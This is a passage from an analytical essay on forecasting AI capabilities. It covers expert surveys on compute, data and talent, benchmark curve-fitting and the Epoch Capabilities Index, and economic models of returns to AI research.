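Other surveys have asked researchers to compare the inputs directly. In a 2019 survey, Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee asked experts how unlimited compute would affect AI progress, and most predicted an increase of at least 50 percent. *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024) summarises that result and points out that the survey included no comparable question about data or talent.

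An expert's answer about unlimited compute can't be converted into an elasticity, but it does suggest a ceiling on how much compute can speed up research. Suppose a research project consists of waiting for computers and doing everything else, with no overlap between the two. If unlimited compute would make the project only 1.5 times as fast, waiting takes up a third of the time and other work takes up the rest. A tenfold speed-up would imply that waiting takes up 90 percent. Real projects are messier, since people can think while a program runs.

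Gelles and colleagues, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, wanted to know whether compute was the main obstacle, as supporters of a national computing resource for researchers tended to assume. In spring and summer 2022 they surveyed AI researchers in the United States and received 410 complete and 123 partial responses. Of those who completed the survey, 67 percent worked at universities and 29 percent in industry.

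Respondents rated how important different inputs were to the success of the project they considered their most significant contribution of the past five years. Ninety percent said specialised knowledge, talent or skills were very or extremely important, compared with 52 percent for large amounts of compute and 51 percent for unique data. They also reported rejecting and abandoning projects more often because they lacked data or researchers than because they lacked compute. Forty-three percent had never rejected a project for lack of compute, though 76 percent had at least sometimes revised one for that reason.

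One question comes close to a conditional forecast. It asked respondents what they would spend the extra money on first if the budget of their current or latest project doubled. Fifty-two percent said they would hire researchers, programmers or engineers. About a fifth would buy compute, and a similar share would collect or clean data.

A laboratory that has divided its money perfectly gains equally from the next dollar spent on people, chips or data, so it should have no strong preference between them. The lopsided answers suggest that most of these researchers were short of people. But the researchers weren't asked how much further the project would have got, which a forecaster needs to know.

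Respondents gave compute more weight when asked about the field as a whole, at least for past progress. The figures below are the shares who strongly agreed that AI progress had resulted, or would result, from each factor.

| Factor | Past decade | Next decade |
|---|---|---|
| More compute | 59% | 40% |
| More or better data | 47% | 44% |
| Greater support for AI projects | 33% | 42% |
| More researchers | 32% | 35% |
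| Better algorithms | 31% | 53% |

This can be consistent with the answers about projects, because a few very large projects can account for much of a field's progress while most of its researchers work on small ones. Gelles and colleagues accept that compute constrains work on large general-purpose models, but they see this as a problem for a small minority. They found that the people who used the most compute worried most about getting enough of it.

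That minority is the group that matters for forecasting what the best AI systems will do, and its situation has changed a great deal since 2022. The survey ran before OpenAI released ChatGPT. By You's estimates, Anthropic spent more than twenty times as much on compute in the third quarter of 2026 as in all of 2023. The average laboratory with $20 million a year, which AI Impacts still used as its example in 2022, is tiny by comparison. I would treat these answers as describing ordinary AI research in 2022, not as a guide to what a frontier laboratory would do with more compute now.

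### Forecasting a threefold acceleration

A 2025 pilot study uses a much better defined outcome. METR, which measures what AI systems can do, worked on it with the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make and combine forecasts. They wanted to know whether AI systems that can do AI research would greatly speed up further progress.

The outcome is growth in effective compute. To compare an early model with a later, better one, METR asks how much more compute developers would have needed to match the later model using the algorithms that existed at the earlier date. METR gives the developers about three months to adapt those algorithms to the larger scale.

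To decide whether two models perform equally well, earlier work often compared how well they predict text. METR objects that this misses improvements made after the main training run, such as those behind reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. It instead imagines a panel of experts who would use benchmarks and other tests to judge the models' relative economic value.

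Participants gave the probability that effective compute would grow by at least as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. If it grew by a factor of g in a typical year of the earlier period, it grew by g⁶ over the six years, and matching that in two years would require growth of g³ a year. Cunningham and colleagues' figures imply a rough range for g, with a low end of 12. At that rate, a threefold acceleration would mean growth of 12³, or about 1,700-fold, a year.

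Eighteen people took part. Eight were specialists in forecasting AI, and five of those had a relevant advanced degree or research experience in machine learning. The other ten were *superforecasters*, people selected for their accuracy in past forecasting tournaments or on a public forecasting site.

The median specialist gave the threefold acceleration a 20 percent chance, and the median superforecaster gave it 8 percent. Both groups doubted that physical compute would start growing much faster. They thought improvements made after the main training run were the most likely to accelerate.

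The participants then answered again on the assumption that AI systems had achieved particular results:

- **Month-long research projects.** If AI systems did better than human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the medians became 20.5 percent for specialists and 18 percent for superforecasters. The gap between the groups shrank from 12 points to 2.5, almost entirely because the superforecasters moved.
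- **Day-long tasks.** If AI systems beat people on RE-Bench, a benchmark of AI research tasks that take about a day, neither group thought it would tell them much. Many of them already expected this to happen by 2027, and an assumption that forecasters already believe can't change their forecast much.
- **Agreement among experts.** If a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, the specialists considered a threefold acceleration more likely than not. Some superforecasters remained far more sceptical.

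METR takes the convergence on month-long projects as a sign that such projects are a better test than shorter tasks of whether AI can automate AI research. That is plausible, and the participants' comments support it. One doubted that RE-Bench captures the novelty and open-ended planning that research needs. But the convergence is based on the medians of two very small groups, and METR itself calls some of its summary figures fragile because participants disagreed by several orders of magnitude on several questions.

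The groups did not converge on what would follow. The study asked about four extreme events, including a doubling or halving of world energy use within a year. The specialists' median forecasts were above 18 percent for every event, while the superforecasters' were below 0.5 percent. Telling both groups to assume a threefold or even tenfold acceleration raised the forecasts but did not close the gap. Their written reasons suggest that they disagreed partly because they interpreted the acceleration differently. The specialists generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that AI had reached human-level general intelligence, while the superforecasters were split on this.

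### Compared with the energy surveys

To elicit an elasticity from experts, a study needs to specify a budget, a date and a measurable outcome. The energy teams usually specified all three, while each of the AI studies specifies only some of them.

| Study | What experts assumed | Date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, funding question | The whole field had half its funding | Past decade | "Progress", as each respondent understood it |
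| Gelles and colleagues | Their own project's budget doubled | None | First spending priority |
| METR | An AI system achieved a stated result | A two-year period before 2029 | Growth in effective compute |
| Nuclear elicitations | A stated research budget | 2030 | Capital cost of a reactor |

AI Impacts varied the amount of money but left the outcome vague. METR defined the outcome carefully and set a date, but none of its conditions specified a budget. Its RE-Bench question asks experts to assume a benchmark score, whereas a ministry would want them to forecast one. An evaluation result is also evidence of how AI research is going, while a budget is something a laboratory can choose.

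None of these studies had experts forecast a benchmark score at a stated research budget, though such a question would not be hard to write. Experts could give low, middle and high estimates of the best score on a named benchmark at the end of 2029, first assuming that a particular laboratory spends $10 billion a year on research, then assuming $20 billion. The question would have to specify whether rival laboratories' budgets also change.

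Those three estimates would also show how unsure each respondent is. Respondents to the AI Impacts survey give a single percentage for each input, so their answers show only how much they disagree with each other. Without each person's uncertainty, we can't calculate the full pooled variance, as Baker and colleagues did for energy.

The studies also differ in how much thought respondents gave their answers. Respondents to Gelles and colleagues' survey took a median of eight minutes to answer more than thirty questions, while Harvard's energy experts spent two to five hours. Large samples don't make up for hurried answers. Averaging a thousand of them removes much of the random error, but if a sizeable share of people misread the question in the same way, as Grace and colleagues suspect, that error remains however many people reply.

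Interviewing a few dozen people at length would be more promising if some of them work at leading laboratories. Laboratory staff know what earlier budget increases achieved, though they also have an interest in larger budgets. An AI study could find the same gap between industry and academic experts as the nuclear study did, so it should ask each person about both budgets and calculate the elasticity from that person's two answers.

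## Predicting benchmark scores from compute

A forecaster can fit a curve to past results instead of asking experts. This avoids the errors experts make when they misread a question or anchor on a published figure, and the conflict of interest of those who work at laboratories and gain from larger budgets. Anyone with the same data and formula will get the same forecast. Forecasters can also test the curve by fitting it without the most recent results and checking how well it predicts them.

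Compute is an obvious input for such a curve because a forecaster can estimate it from a laboratory's spending on chips but has no way to count good ideas. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a report that Google DeepMind commissioned, argues that compute also matters more than the other inputs. According to the report, the most important new algorithms were general methods that let developers use more compute, and there is some evidence that researchers need more compute to find such algorithms. Data is less of a constraint for now, partly because developers can use compute to generate more of it. If this is right, better algorithms and more data tend to come with more compute, so a forecaster who tracks compute also indirectly tracks the other two.

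### Fitting an S-shaped curve

If we plot the scores on a benchmark against the logarithm of training compute, they usually form an S. The weakest models score close to zero, then scores climb quickly over some range of compute, and finally they level off near 100 percent. The standard formula for such a curve is the logistic function,

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(x − m)))

where x is the natural logarithm of training compute. The *midpoint* m is the value of x at which the score is 50 percent, and the *slope* α sets how quickly the score rises around that point. A one-unit increase in x, which means 2.7 times as much compute, adds roughly α/4 to the score there, so a slope of 0.6 gives about 15 percentage points. Forecasters who lack compute figures can use the release date as x.

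Fitting the curve is easier after rearranging the formula into a straight line:

ln(score / (1 − score)) = α(x − m)

On an imaginary benchmark, a model trained with 10²⁴ operations scores 10 percent and one trained with 10²⁵ scores 30 percent. The log-odds of these scores are −2.20 and −0.85, so ten times the compute adds 1.35. Another tenfold increase, to 10²⁶ operations, would bring the log-odds to 0.50, or a score of 62 percent. The slope is 1.35 divided by the natural log of 10 (2.303), or 0.59, and the midpoint, where the score is 50 percent, is at about 4 × 10²⁵ operations.

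If the forecaster had held back a third model, trained with 10²⁶ operations, which scored 55 percent, the error would be 7 percentage points. With many models, the average of such errors shows roughly how far to trust the curve for the next tenfold increase. The models held back should be the largest or most recent ones, because a random selection would mostly test whether the curve can fill gaps between known results, which is much easier than extending it.

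Random guessing scores 25 percent on four-option multiple-choice questions, and mistakes in the answer key can keep even a perfect model below 100 percent. The analyst therefore fits the S-curve between those limits rather than between 0 and 100 percent.

An S-curve fitted to benchmark scores is least reliable when the benchmark is new. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, cite David Owen's 2024 work for the point that forecasting is especially hard before scores reach the steep part of the curve. For example, if one model gets 1 of 100 questions right and another, with ten times the compute, gets 2 right, the fitted curve reaches its midpoint, a score of 50%, after about 5.5 more tenfold increases in compute. If one lucky answer had raised the second model's score to 3, the curve would reach its midpoint after about 3.1 more tenfold increases, and the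 estimate of the compute needed would be lower by a factor of more than 200.

### Joining benchmarks into one index

Benchmarks also wear out quickly, often within months, as models approach the ceiling. To follow progress for longer, Ho and colleagues combine 38 of them into a single scale. The method resembles one from educational testing, where it lets examiners compare students who sat different exams. Each model m has an ability C, and each benchmark b has a difficulty D and a slope α:

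expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α_b(C_m − D_b)))

This is the same curve as before, with ability in place of log compute and difficulty in place of the midpoint. A model should score 50 percent when its ability equals the benchmark's difficulty.

Nobody observes abilities, difficulties or slopes directly, so a program estimates them all together from 1,324 scores by 179 models. It starts with every ability and difficulty at zero and every slope at one, then adjusts them until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. This works because different models took some of the same benchmarks. If one model took an old benchmark and a harder one, and a second model took that harder benchmark and a very new one, the shared benchmark links the old one to the new one. Models with results on three or fewer benchmarks provide too few links, so Ho and colleagues leave them out.

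The scores alone cannot fix the scale, because adding 10 to every ability and difficulty changes no predicted score, and neither does doubling them all while halving every slope. Epoch AI publishes an updated version of the scale as the *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI), and fixes it by setting Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the current version also estimates a range for each model. For example, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 has an ECI of 162.5 in Epoch AI's data, with a 90 percent interval from 159 to 166.

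The calculation of the index uses neither compute nor release date, so any steady rise with compute is not built into the method. But choosing the benchmarks involves judgement, and Ho and colleagues think theirs probably lean towards mathematics and reasoning.

A single number also misses differences between models. Anthropic's Claude models do better than their abilities predict on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and several do worse on GeoBench, which involves images. But ability predicts METR's *time horizon*, a measure from outside the index, fairly well. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes at a stated success rate. Ho and colleagues fitted a line from ability to the logarithm of the time horizon using about 60 percent of the models, and kept the rest to validate it. They report that ability accounts for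 85 percent of the variation in log time horizon. For the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data, the median share is 62 percent.

Forecasting through time is harder. A straight line fitted to the abilities of leading models up to September 2024 slightly underestimates the abilities of models released over the following year, probably because developers started releasing reasoning models around then. Epoch AI finds that the highest ECI has risen 14 points a year since that month, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. At 6 points a year from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score, the highest ECI would have been about 142 in June 2026, but Claude Fable 5 reached 162 that month.

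### From compute to a score

Cunningham and colleagues report that a regression of ECI on the natural logarithm of training compute, across the models for which Epoch AI has data, has a slope of about 6.5. They describe the relationship as close to a straight line over many orders of magnitude:

ECI = 6.5 × ln(compute) + constant

Multiplying compute by ten raises its natural logarithm by 2.303, and so raises the ECI by 6.5 × 2.303, or about 15 points. That is three quarters of the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Doubling compute adds about 4.5 points.

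The forecaster then uses a benchmark's curve to convert the new ECI into a score. Epoch AI compares WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning problems, with ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but WeirdML's slope is 0.08 and ARC-AGI's is 0.21. A model with an ECI of 145.4 should score 50 percent on both. With ten times the compute, its ECI would be about 160, and its expected scores would be 77 percent on WeirdML and 96 percent on ARC-AGI.

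### A thousand times more compute

*AI in 2030* extrapolates compute for the whole industry. If training compute keeps growing four- to fivefold a year, the largest models of 2030 will use 1,000 times as much compute as the leading models did when the report came out. Epoch AI then works out what else has to grow for that to happen.

The chips and buildings for such a model would cost about $200 billion, close to 1 percent of US GDP. The largest training runs would need gigawatts of electricity, approaching the average demand of a large city. Human-written text may run short, so developers would rely more on images, video and AI-generated data. Investors would also have to believe that AI can automate a substantial part of the economy. Epoch AI sees no compelling reason for growth to stop before 2030, but lists investor sentiment, tight regulation and shortages of chips or power among the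 most likely causes of a slowdown.

The total computing power of installed AI chips is growing 2.3-fold a year, while the largest training runs are growing 4.5-fold a year. Runs can grow faster than the total because a single frontier run uses just 2.5 percent of it while under way. If both rates continued, one run would need every AI chip in the world after about five and a half years.

At the slope of 6.5, a thousandfold increase in compute adds about 45 ECI points. Epoch AI's own predictions use simple extrapolation from individual benchmarks, which suggests that by 2030 AI systems will be able to write complex scientific software from a plain description, help mathematicians turn proof sketches into formal proofs, and answer open-ended questions about biology protocols. Epoch AI treats these abilities as a minimum, because extrapolation only works once scores on a benchmark have started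 to rise. It does not try to predict when AI will match skilled people at every cognitive task, partly because existing benchmarks may leave out the hardest things people do.

### If compute grows more slowly

OpenAI's spending projections, as the press reported them in September 2025, imply that its compute will grow more slowly from about 2028. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) estimate in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* how this slowdown would affect METR's time horizon.

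In their model, the time horizon Y depends on effective compute, which is algorithmic efficiency A times training compute C. Researchers improve algorithms at a rate that depends on experimental compute E and on how advanced the algorithms already are:

Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

If E grows at a steady rate, A settles into growing λ/β times as fast. (That ratio is the return to research in this model.) When training and experimental compute both grow at rate g, the growth rate of the time horizon is therefore

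γ × (1 + λ/β) × g

where γ is the elasticity of the time horizon with respect to training compute, with algorithms held fixed. Between 2019 and 2025 the time horizon doubled about every seven months, while compute also grew at a roughly constant rate. Whitfill and colleagues infer that γ is constant, so halving the growth rate of compute eventually halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

Whitfill and colleagues check this with two groups of models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, each with several sizes that use the same algorithms. On logarithmic axes, time horizon rises with compute in a nearly straight line, with a similar slope for both groups. They estimate γ at 0.454, so ten times the training compute makes the time horizon 2.8 times as long. The evidence is thin, because they inferred the Qwen time horizons from benchmark scores and measured the Llama ones less carefully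 than METR usually does.

If past trends continue, AI systems will complete month-long tasks with a 50 percent success rate by 2029, but with OpenAI's projected compute they will not do so until 2033. At an 80 percent success rate, the delay is seven years. More distant milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them happens after compute growth slows. The Llama and Qwen lines also flatten slightly at the top. If that flattening is real, the delays lengthen, from two years to seven for week-long tasks at 50 percent success.

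These delays depend on the assumption that research needs only compute. With human researchers added to the model, halving compute growth still slows the time horizon's growth by about 45 percent, instead of 50. But Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that the model rules out a future in which AI systems improve algorithms ever faster without more compute.

The assumption of steady growth is also open to doubt. Ho and colleagues find that the ability of leading models grew almost twice as fast after about April 2024 as before. Their test also found an acceleration in 38 percent of simulated histories that had none, but they point to METR's data, where the doubling time may have fallen from seven months to four in 2024. Unless compute growth sped up in the same proportion, something else drove the change.

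### One trend, several causes

Newer models tend to be built with more compute, better algorithms and larger research budgets. A regression across models may therefore attribute gains from better algorithms to compute. Cunningham and colleagues use the slope of 6.5 as if algorithms stayed the same, although the models in the regression span years of algorithmic progress.

Comparing models of different sizes from the same family avoids much of this problem, because the developer used the same algorithms and data for all of them. Ho and colleagues do this for three generations of Llama and find an average slope of 0.168 on their scale. GPT-5 is 0.84 units above Claude 3.5 Sonnet on that scale. The same gap is fixed at 20 points on the ECI, so one unit is about 24 ECI points. The slope within families is therefore about 4.0 ECI points per unit of log compute.

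There is also a slope along the frontier, meaning the best models at each date. If the frontier rises 14 points a year while training compute grows 4.5-fold, the slope is 14 / ln 4.5, or about 9.3.

| Comparison | ECI points per unit of log compute | ECI points for ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| Sizes within a Llama family | 4.0 | 9 |
| All models with compute data | 6.5 | 15 |
| Best models over time | 9.3 | 21 |

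The slope is smallest where algorithms are the same and largest where they improve along with compute, as we would expect if the objection is right. The time horizon also fits. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, 5 ECI points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon when the index launched. At that rate, a gain of 15 points would make the time horizon 8 times as long, and a gain of 9 points would make it about 3.5 times as long, which is closer to Whitfill and colleagues' 2.8.

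The slope within families is uncertain, though. Llama 2's largest model took about ten times as much compute to train as its smallest and scores 15 ECI points higher, as a slope of 6.5 predicts. Llama 3.1's largest model took about 50 times as much compute as its smallest but scores less than 14 points higher, when a slope of 6.5 predicts 25. Whitfill and colleagues suggest that the gain is smaller because Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same text, whereas a developer with more compute would normally increase the data as well as the model's size. If so, comparisons within a family understate the gains from well-used compute, and the true slope is probably between 4.0 and 6.5.

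Extrapolation doesn't require knowing how much compute, algorithms and spending each contributed to past gains. If all three keep growing together as before, the ECI should keep rising about 14 points a year. That is a good enough basis for forecasting AI capabilities in 2028 for someone who expects the industry to carry on as it has, but reasoning models show that the joint trend can change.

The reply fails when the inputs no longer grow together. For example, if training compute stopped growing, better algorithms alone would still add about 0.3 units (7 ECI points) a year by Ho and colleagues' central estimate, which is half the current rate. Their range is 0.1 to 0.5 units. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, progress would gradually fade if experimental compute stopped growing too.

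Cunningham and colleagues describe a more extreme case, in which new algorithms help only if training runs are large enough to use them. Progress would then stop at some point after compute stopped growing. They also suggest a less pessimistic reading, in which laboratories developed algorithms for large training runs because they expected to have them, and would look for different ones if compute were scarce. Past data cannot settle this because compute kept growing throughout.

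The reply also doesn't help a ministry or laboratory that wants to know the effect of its own budget. If a laboratory doubles its training compute and changes nothing else, the first two rows of the table imply a gain of 2.8 to 4.5 ECI points. Using the frontier trend would give 6.5.

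## Estimating returns to research from past inputs and results

A curve fitted to past scores gives some idea of what a larger training run will achieve, but a research budget also pays for better algorithms. Economists estimate how much algorithms will improve by comparing how fast research effort grew in the past with how fast the technology improved.

This method relies on what happened rather than on what people think would have happened, which is a big advantage when survey respondents can't agree on what "progress" means. It also treats research effort as a cause, so a forecaster can change the effort in one laboratory while holding everything else fixed. AI has a short history, but economists can use evidence from computer chips, crops and chess programs because they apply the same equation to all of them. Because the assumptions are explicit, someone who thinks a forecast is too optimistic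 about hiring can change that parameter and see how much difference it makes.

### The Jones model

Most of this work starts from a model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain the growth of whole economies. Whitfill and colleagues' equation for algorithms is one version of it. If A is algorithmic efficiency and R is research effort, then

dA/dt = θ × R^λ × A^(1−β)

where θ is a constant that depends on the units. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of efficiency, g_A, which is easier to interpret:

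g_A = θ × R^λ × A^(−β)

The exponent λ accounts for duplicated effort. Research teams often run the same experiment or pursue the same idea, so twice as many researchers usually find less than twice as many improvements. If λ is 0.5, doubling the effort multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.5, an increase of about 41 percent. If λ is 1, there is no duplication and the growth rate doubles.

The exponent β describes whether ideas become harder to find. When β is above zero, each improvement of the same proportional size takes more work than the last, because researchers have already made the easy ones. With β at 0.5, for example, the growth rate halves each time efficiency quadruples, unless research effort rises to compensate. A negative β would mean that earlier discoveries make later ones easier.

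If β were zero, a permanent increase in a ministry's research budget would make efficiency grow faster forever. If β is above zero, the increase speeds up growth for a while, but growth then returns to its old rate, leaving efficiency at a permanently higher *level*.

### Are ideas getting harder to find?

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) test whether a constant number of researchers can keep a technology growing at a constant rate. They define research productivity as the growth rate divided by the number of researchers, and check whether it stays the same over time.

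The study's best-known case is Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. That rate has been steady, but by the time of the study each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research productivity had therefore fallen by about 6.8 percent a year. For crop yields it fell by about 5 percent a year, and research on cancer and heart disease showed a similar decline. It also fell at more than 85 percent of the firms sampled.

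Research productivity could fall in every case study yet hold steady for the whole economy if researchers exhaust each technology but keep inventing new ones. Bloom and colleagues checked this with US data going back to the 1930s. They divided spending on research and other intellectual property by the wages of highly educated workers, so that a rise in pay would not look like a rise in research effort. By this measure, effort grew 23-fold while the economy's productivity growth fell by nearly half, so research productivity fell by a factor of 41.

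Alston and Pardey (2022), in *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find?*, object that the finding depends on Bloom and colleagues' definition of ideas, under which a steady flow of ideas produces steady exponential growth. Going from a million transistors to two million then counts the same as going from a billion to two billion, although the second step adds a thousand times as many transistors. Bloom and colleagues concede that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" might be a more accurate version of their paper's title. The objection matters little for AI, because forecasters want to predict exponential growth in algorithmic efficiency.

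Dividing growth by the number of researchers assumes that λ is 1, meaning that useful effort rises in proportion to the number of researchers. If λ were 0.5, the 18-fold rise in researchers would have raised useful effort only 4.2-fold (the square root of 18), and much of the apparent decline in research productivity would be due to duplicated work rather than to ideas becoming harder to find.

### The return to research

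Fortunately, a forecaster interested in the long run can do without separate values for λ and β. Taking logarithms of the growth equation gives

ln g_A = ln θ + λ ln R − β ln A

and differentiating with respect to time gives

d(ln g_A)/dt = λ × g_R − β × g_A

where g_R is the growth rate of research effort. If efficiency grows at a steady rate, the left-hand side is zero, so λ × g_R = β × g_A and

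return to research = λ/β = g_A / g_R

The return to research is therefore the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. For Moore's Law, transistor density grew about 35 percent a year and effort about 6.8 percent, which implies a return of roughly 5. One percent more research on chips eventually raised density by about 5 percent, even though research productivity fell throughout. Bloom and colleagues' result doesn't imply that research has stopped producing gains, though people sometimes read it that way.

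For software, the best data come from Stockfish, an open-source chess program. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) uses it as a case study for several ways of estimating the Jones model. Developers updated Stockfish frequently between 2013 and 2024, and each version can play as well as an older one with less computation, which provides a detailed record of its efficiency. Efficiency rose steadily, with small fluctuations and one large jump in 2020, when the developers introduced neural networks. Dividing one growth rate by the other ignores the fluctuations and the jump, so Erdil and colleagues also propose methods that treat progress as partly random. One of these, meant for cases where data are scarce, starts from prior beliefs about the parameters.

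*GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of how AI automation could affect the economy, draws on this work. It reports the work's estimates of about 0.4 for λ for Stockfish and around 1.25 for the return to research for software in several fields, including chess and computer vision. These imply that β is 0.4/1.25, or 0.32. *GATE* cites a much higher return for hardware, an estimate of 5.2 for the processors used in AI, which is close to the figure for Moore's Law.

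A return of 1.25 is a long-run figure, and the full gain can take years. Suppose λ is 0.4 and β is 0.32, efficiency has been tripling every year, and the whole field permanently doubles its research effort. The growth rate of efficiency immediately rises by 32 percent. Compared with what it would have been without the doubling, efficiency is about 33 percent higher after one year, 60 percent higher after two, 108 percent higher after five, and eventually about 140 percent higher. The elasticity is 0.41 after one year and 0.67 after two, so a forecaster who used 1.25 for a date two years away would greatly overestimate the gain.

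To calculate the short-run gain, though, the forecaster does need λ by itself, and past data often can't provide it. If effort and efficiency have both grown smoothly, many combinations of λ and β fit equally well. Erdil and colleagues say that analysts frequently can't reject even a λ of zero, which would mean that effort had no effect. This is the most serious problem with the approach, because the equation treats effort as a cause, while the data may show only that effort and efficiency rose together. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that laboratories could run experiments that give teams random amounts of labour and compute, although they admit this would be expensive.

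It can also be unclear whose effort to count. For a chess program, an analyst could count the people who work on the leading programs or everyone in the world who works on game-playing software. In an invented example, efficiency doubles in a year in which the first group also doubles and the second grows 20 percent. The return is 1 by the first count and 3.8 by the second. Bloom and colleagues abandoned some case studies for this reason. There is a long, detailed record of the price of artificial light, but the price fell because of research on generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs, and they could not construct one measure of effort that covered all of it.

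### A worked example for AI

For AI, a measure of research effort must include both compute and people. Cunningham and colleagues combine the inputs by averaging their growth rates, weighted by each input's share of spending. If managers divide the budget well, an input's share of spending equals its elasticity. If they divide it badly, the shares still reflect what they believe each input is worth.

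They cite estimates that staff at leading laboratories grows two- to threefold a year and the world's stock of AI computing power about 3.3-fold, and that researchers' pay makes up around a third of the cost of developing a model. If researchers grow 2.5-fold with a third of the spending, and compute grows 3.3-fold with the other two thirds, then

g_R = (1/3) × ln 2.5 + (2/3) × ln 3.3 = 0.305 + 0.796 ≈ 1.10

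which means that research effort roughly triples every year. The return then depends on how fast algorithmic efficiency grows, and the published estimates differ widely.

| Yearly growth in efficiency | In logarithms | Return to research | Long-run effect of doubling effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 0.41 | 0.4 | Efficiency rises 29% |
| 3-fold | 1.10 | 1.0 | Efficiency doubles |
| 10-fold | 2.30 | 2.1 | Efficiency rises more than fourfold |

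Changing the inputs matters far less. With threefold growth in efficiency, the return is 1.07 if staff doubles each year and 0.95 if it triples.

The estimates of efficiency growth differ partly because they measure different things. The lowest is for small models, and the middle one covers only the main training run. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper on the consequences of very rapid AI progress, starts from the same threefold growth but adds an informal estimate by Anthropic that improvements after the main training run contribute another factor of three. These improvements include better prompting, using software tools and choosing the best of several answers. The combined ninefold growth would put the return at 2.0. The wider measure seems to match research effort better, since that effort goes into every stage of development, but it is also less certain.

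Researchers don't observe algorithmic efficiency directly. They normally take the growth in capability, subtract what the growth in training compute should have contributed, and attribute the rest to algorithms. The remainder therefore also includes the effects of better data and any errors in the estimates of training compute.

The formula also requires steady growth, and research effort may no longer be growing steadily. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI systems for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues leave this compute out for lack of data. If it were just 5 percent of research spending and kept growing at that pace, g_R would be about 1.5 instead of 1.1, and the estimated return, assuming threefold growth in efficiency, would fall from 1.0 to about 0.7. That lower estimate could also be misleading,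 because efficiency responds to effort with a delay, so the ratio understates how productive research is right after a burst of effort.

### From research effort to money

A ministry sets a budget in dollars, not in units of effort. *GATE* has the same growth equation for software as the Jones model, but with research spending in place of effort, so it needs a value of λ that applies to money. It gets this value by multiplying two elasticities:

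0.4 (from labour to the growth rate) × 0.35 (from money to labour) = 0.14

The second number implies that doubling the money increases the labour by only 27 percent, since 2^0.35 is about 1.27. The rest of the added money presumably goes to higher pay, or to recruits who are less productive than existing staff.

The result is an elasticity of the *growth rate* of efficiency. If a government or an industry doubled its spending on software research, efficiency would grow 2^0.14 times as fast, or about 10 percent faster. In *GATE*, software efficiency grows by about 70 percent a year at the start of 2025, so the extra spending would make it roughly 7 percent higher after one year. In the long run, the elasticity of efficiency with respect to spending is 0.14/0.32, or 0.44, so doubling spending would raise efficiency by about 35 percent.

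Neither number has much support. The 0.4 comes from one chess program, and *GATE* says it anchors only "weakly" to it. There is no obvious reason for teams at AI laboratories to duplicate each other's work exactly as much as chess programmers do. *GATE* gives no source for the 0.35. Its range for the product of the two numbers runs from 0.0625 to 1, so doubling the budget could speed up growth by anything from 4 to 100 percent.

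The 0.35 also concerns hiring. *GATE* estimates the world's initial spending on software research at $5 billion a year by multiplying 50,000 researchers by $100,000 each, which leaves out experimental compute. Anthropic spent nearly half that amount on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2025. A forecaster who applies 0.14 to a laboratory that spends most of its money on chips is using it well outside the case it came from.

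*GATE* adds a limit on how efficient software can become, and growth slows as efficiency approaches it. Epoch AI calls its estimate of the limit highly speculative and gives a range from 50 times to 100 million times the 2025 level. If efficiency tripled every year without slowing, it would reach the low end of that range in less than four years.

### Five decades of AI in one equation

Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, compare research inputs with results over about five decades. They use a Cobb–Douglas production function, a standard equation in economics:

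Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

Y is a measure of AI progress, K is computing power, L is labour and A is a general productivity term (not algorithmic efficiency here). The exponent α is the elasticity of progress with respect to computing power, and 1 − α is the elasticity with respect to labour.

To measure K, they divide each year's US investment in computers by that year's price of computing power, add up the results and subtract depreciation. For L, they use census counts of computer scientists and systems analysts. They compare these inputs with six measures of progress: AI papers, AI patents, the ratings of chess programs, a language benchmark, an image benchmark, and an index they built from 8,858 combinations of tasks and datasets.

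Douglas and Verstyuk put α at 0.20, which makes the elasticity for labour 0.80. Doubling computing power would then raise output by about 15 percent, and doubling the number of researchers would raise it by about 74 percent. They took these elasticities from 2017 US accounts for the research and development industry, where pay made up about 80 percent of value added, rather than from the AI data. They then adjusted only the height of the curve for each measure of progress.

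The curve accounts for 93 percent of the variation in patents, 88 percent in papers, and between 66 and 79 percent in the other measures. It also offers an explanation for why AI papers and patents doubled only every ten years while computing power doubled about every two. Computing power grows about 32-fold in ten years, and 32^0.2 is 2, so the curve predicts that papers and patents will double in that time.

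Douglas and Verstyuk's analysis is stronger because they took α from a separate source instead of choosing it to match the AI data. But a close fit is weak evidence when inputs and outputs both rose for decades. Some comparisons also use very few data points, with only nine for the language benchmark.

Benchmark performance grew much faster than the equation predicts, doubling every two and a half to three years. Douglas and Verstyuk suspect that AI research has been taking a growing share of all computing, which K does not capture. If computing power for AI research had quadrupled every year, as training compute did between 2010 and 2022, an α of 0.2 would make output double every two and a half years, in line with the benchmarks. This supports their explanation, but it also shows that the equation's fit depends heavily on which computers one counts.

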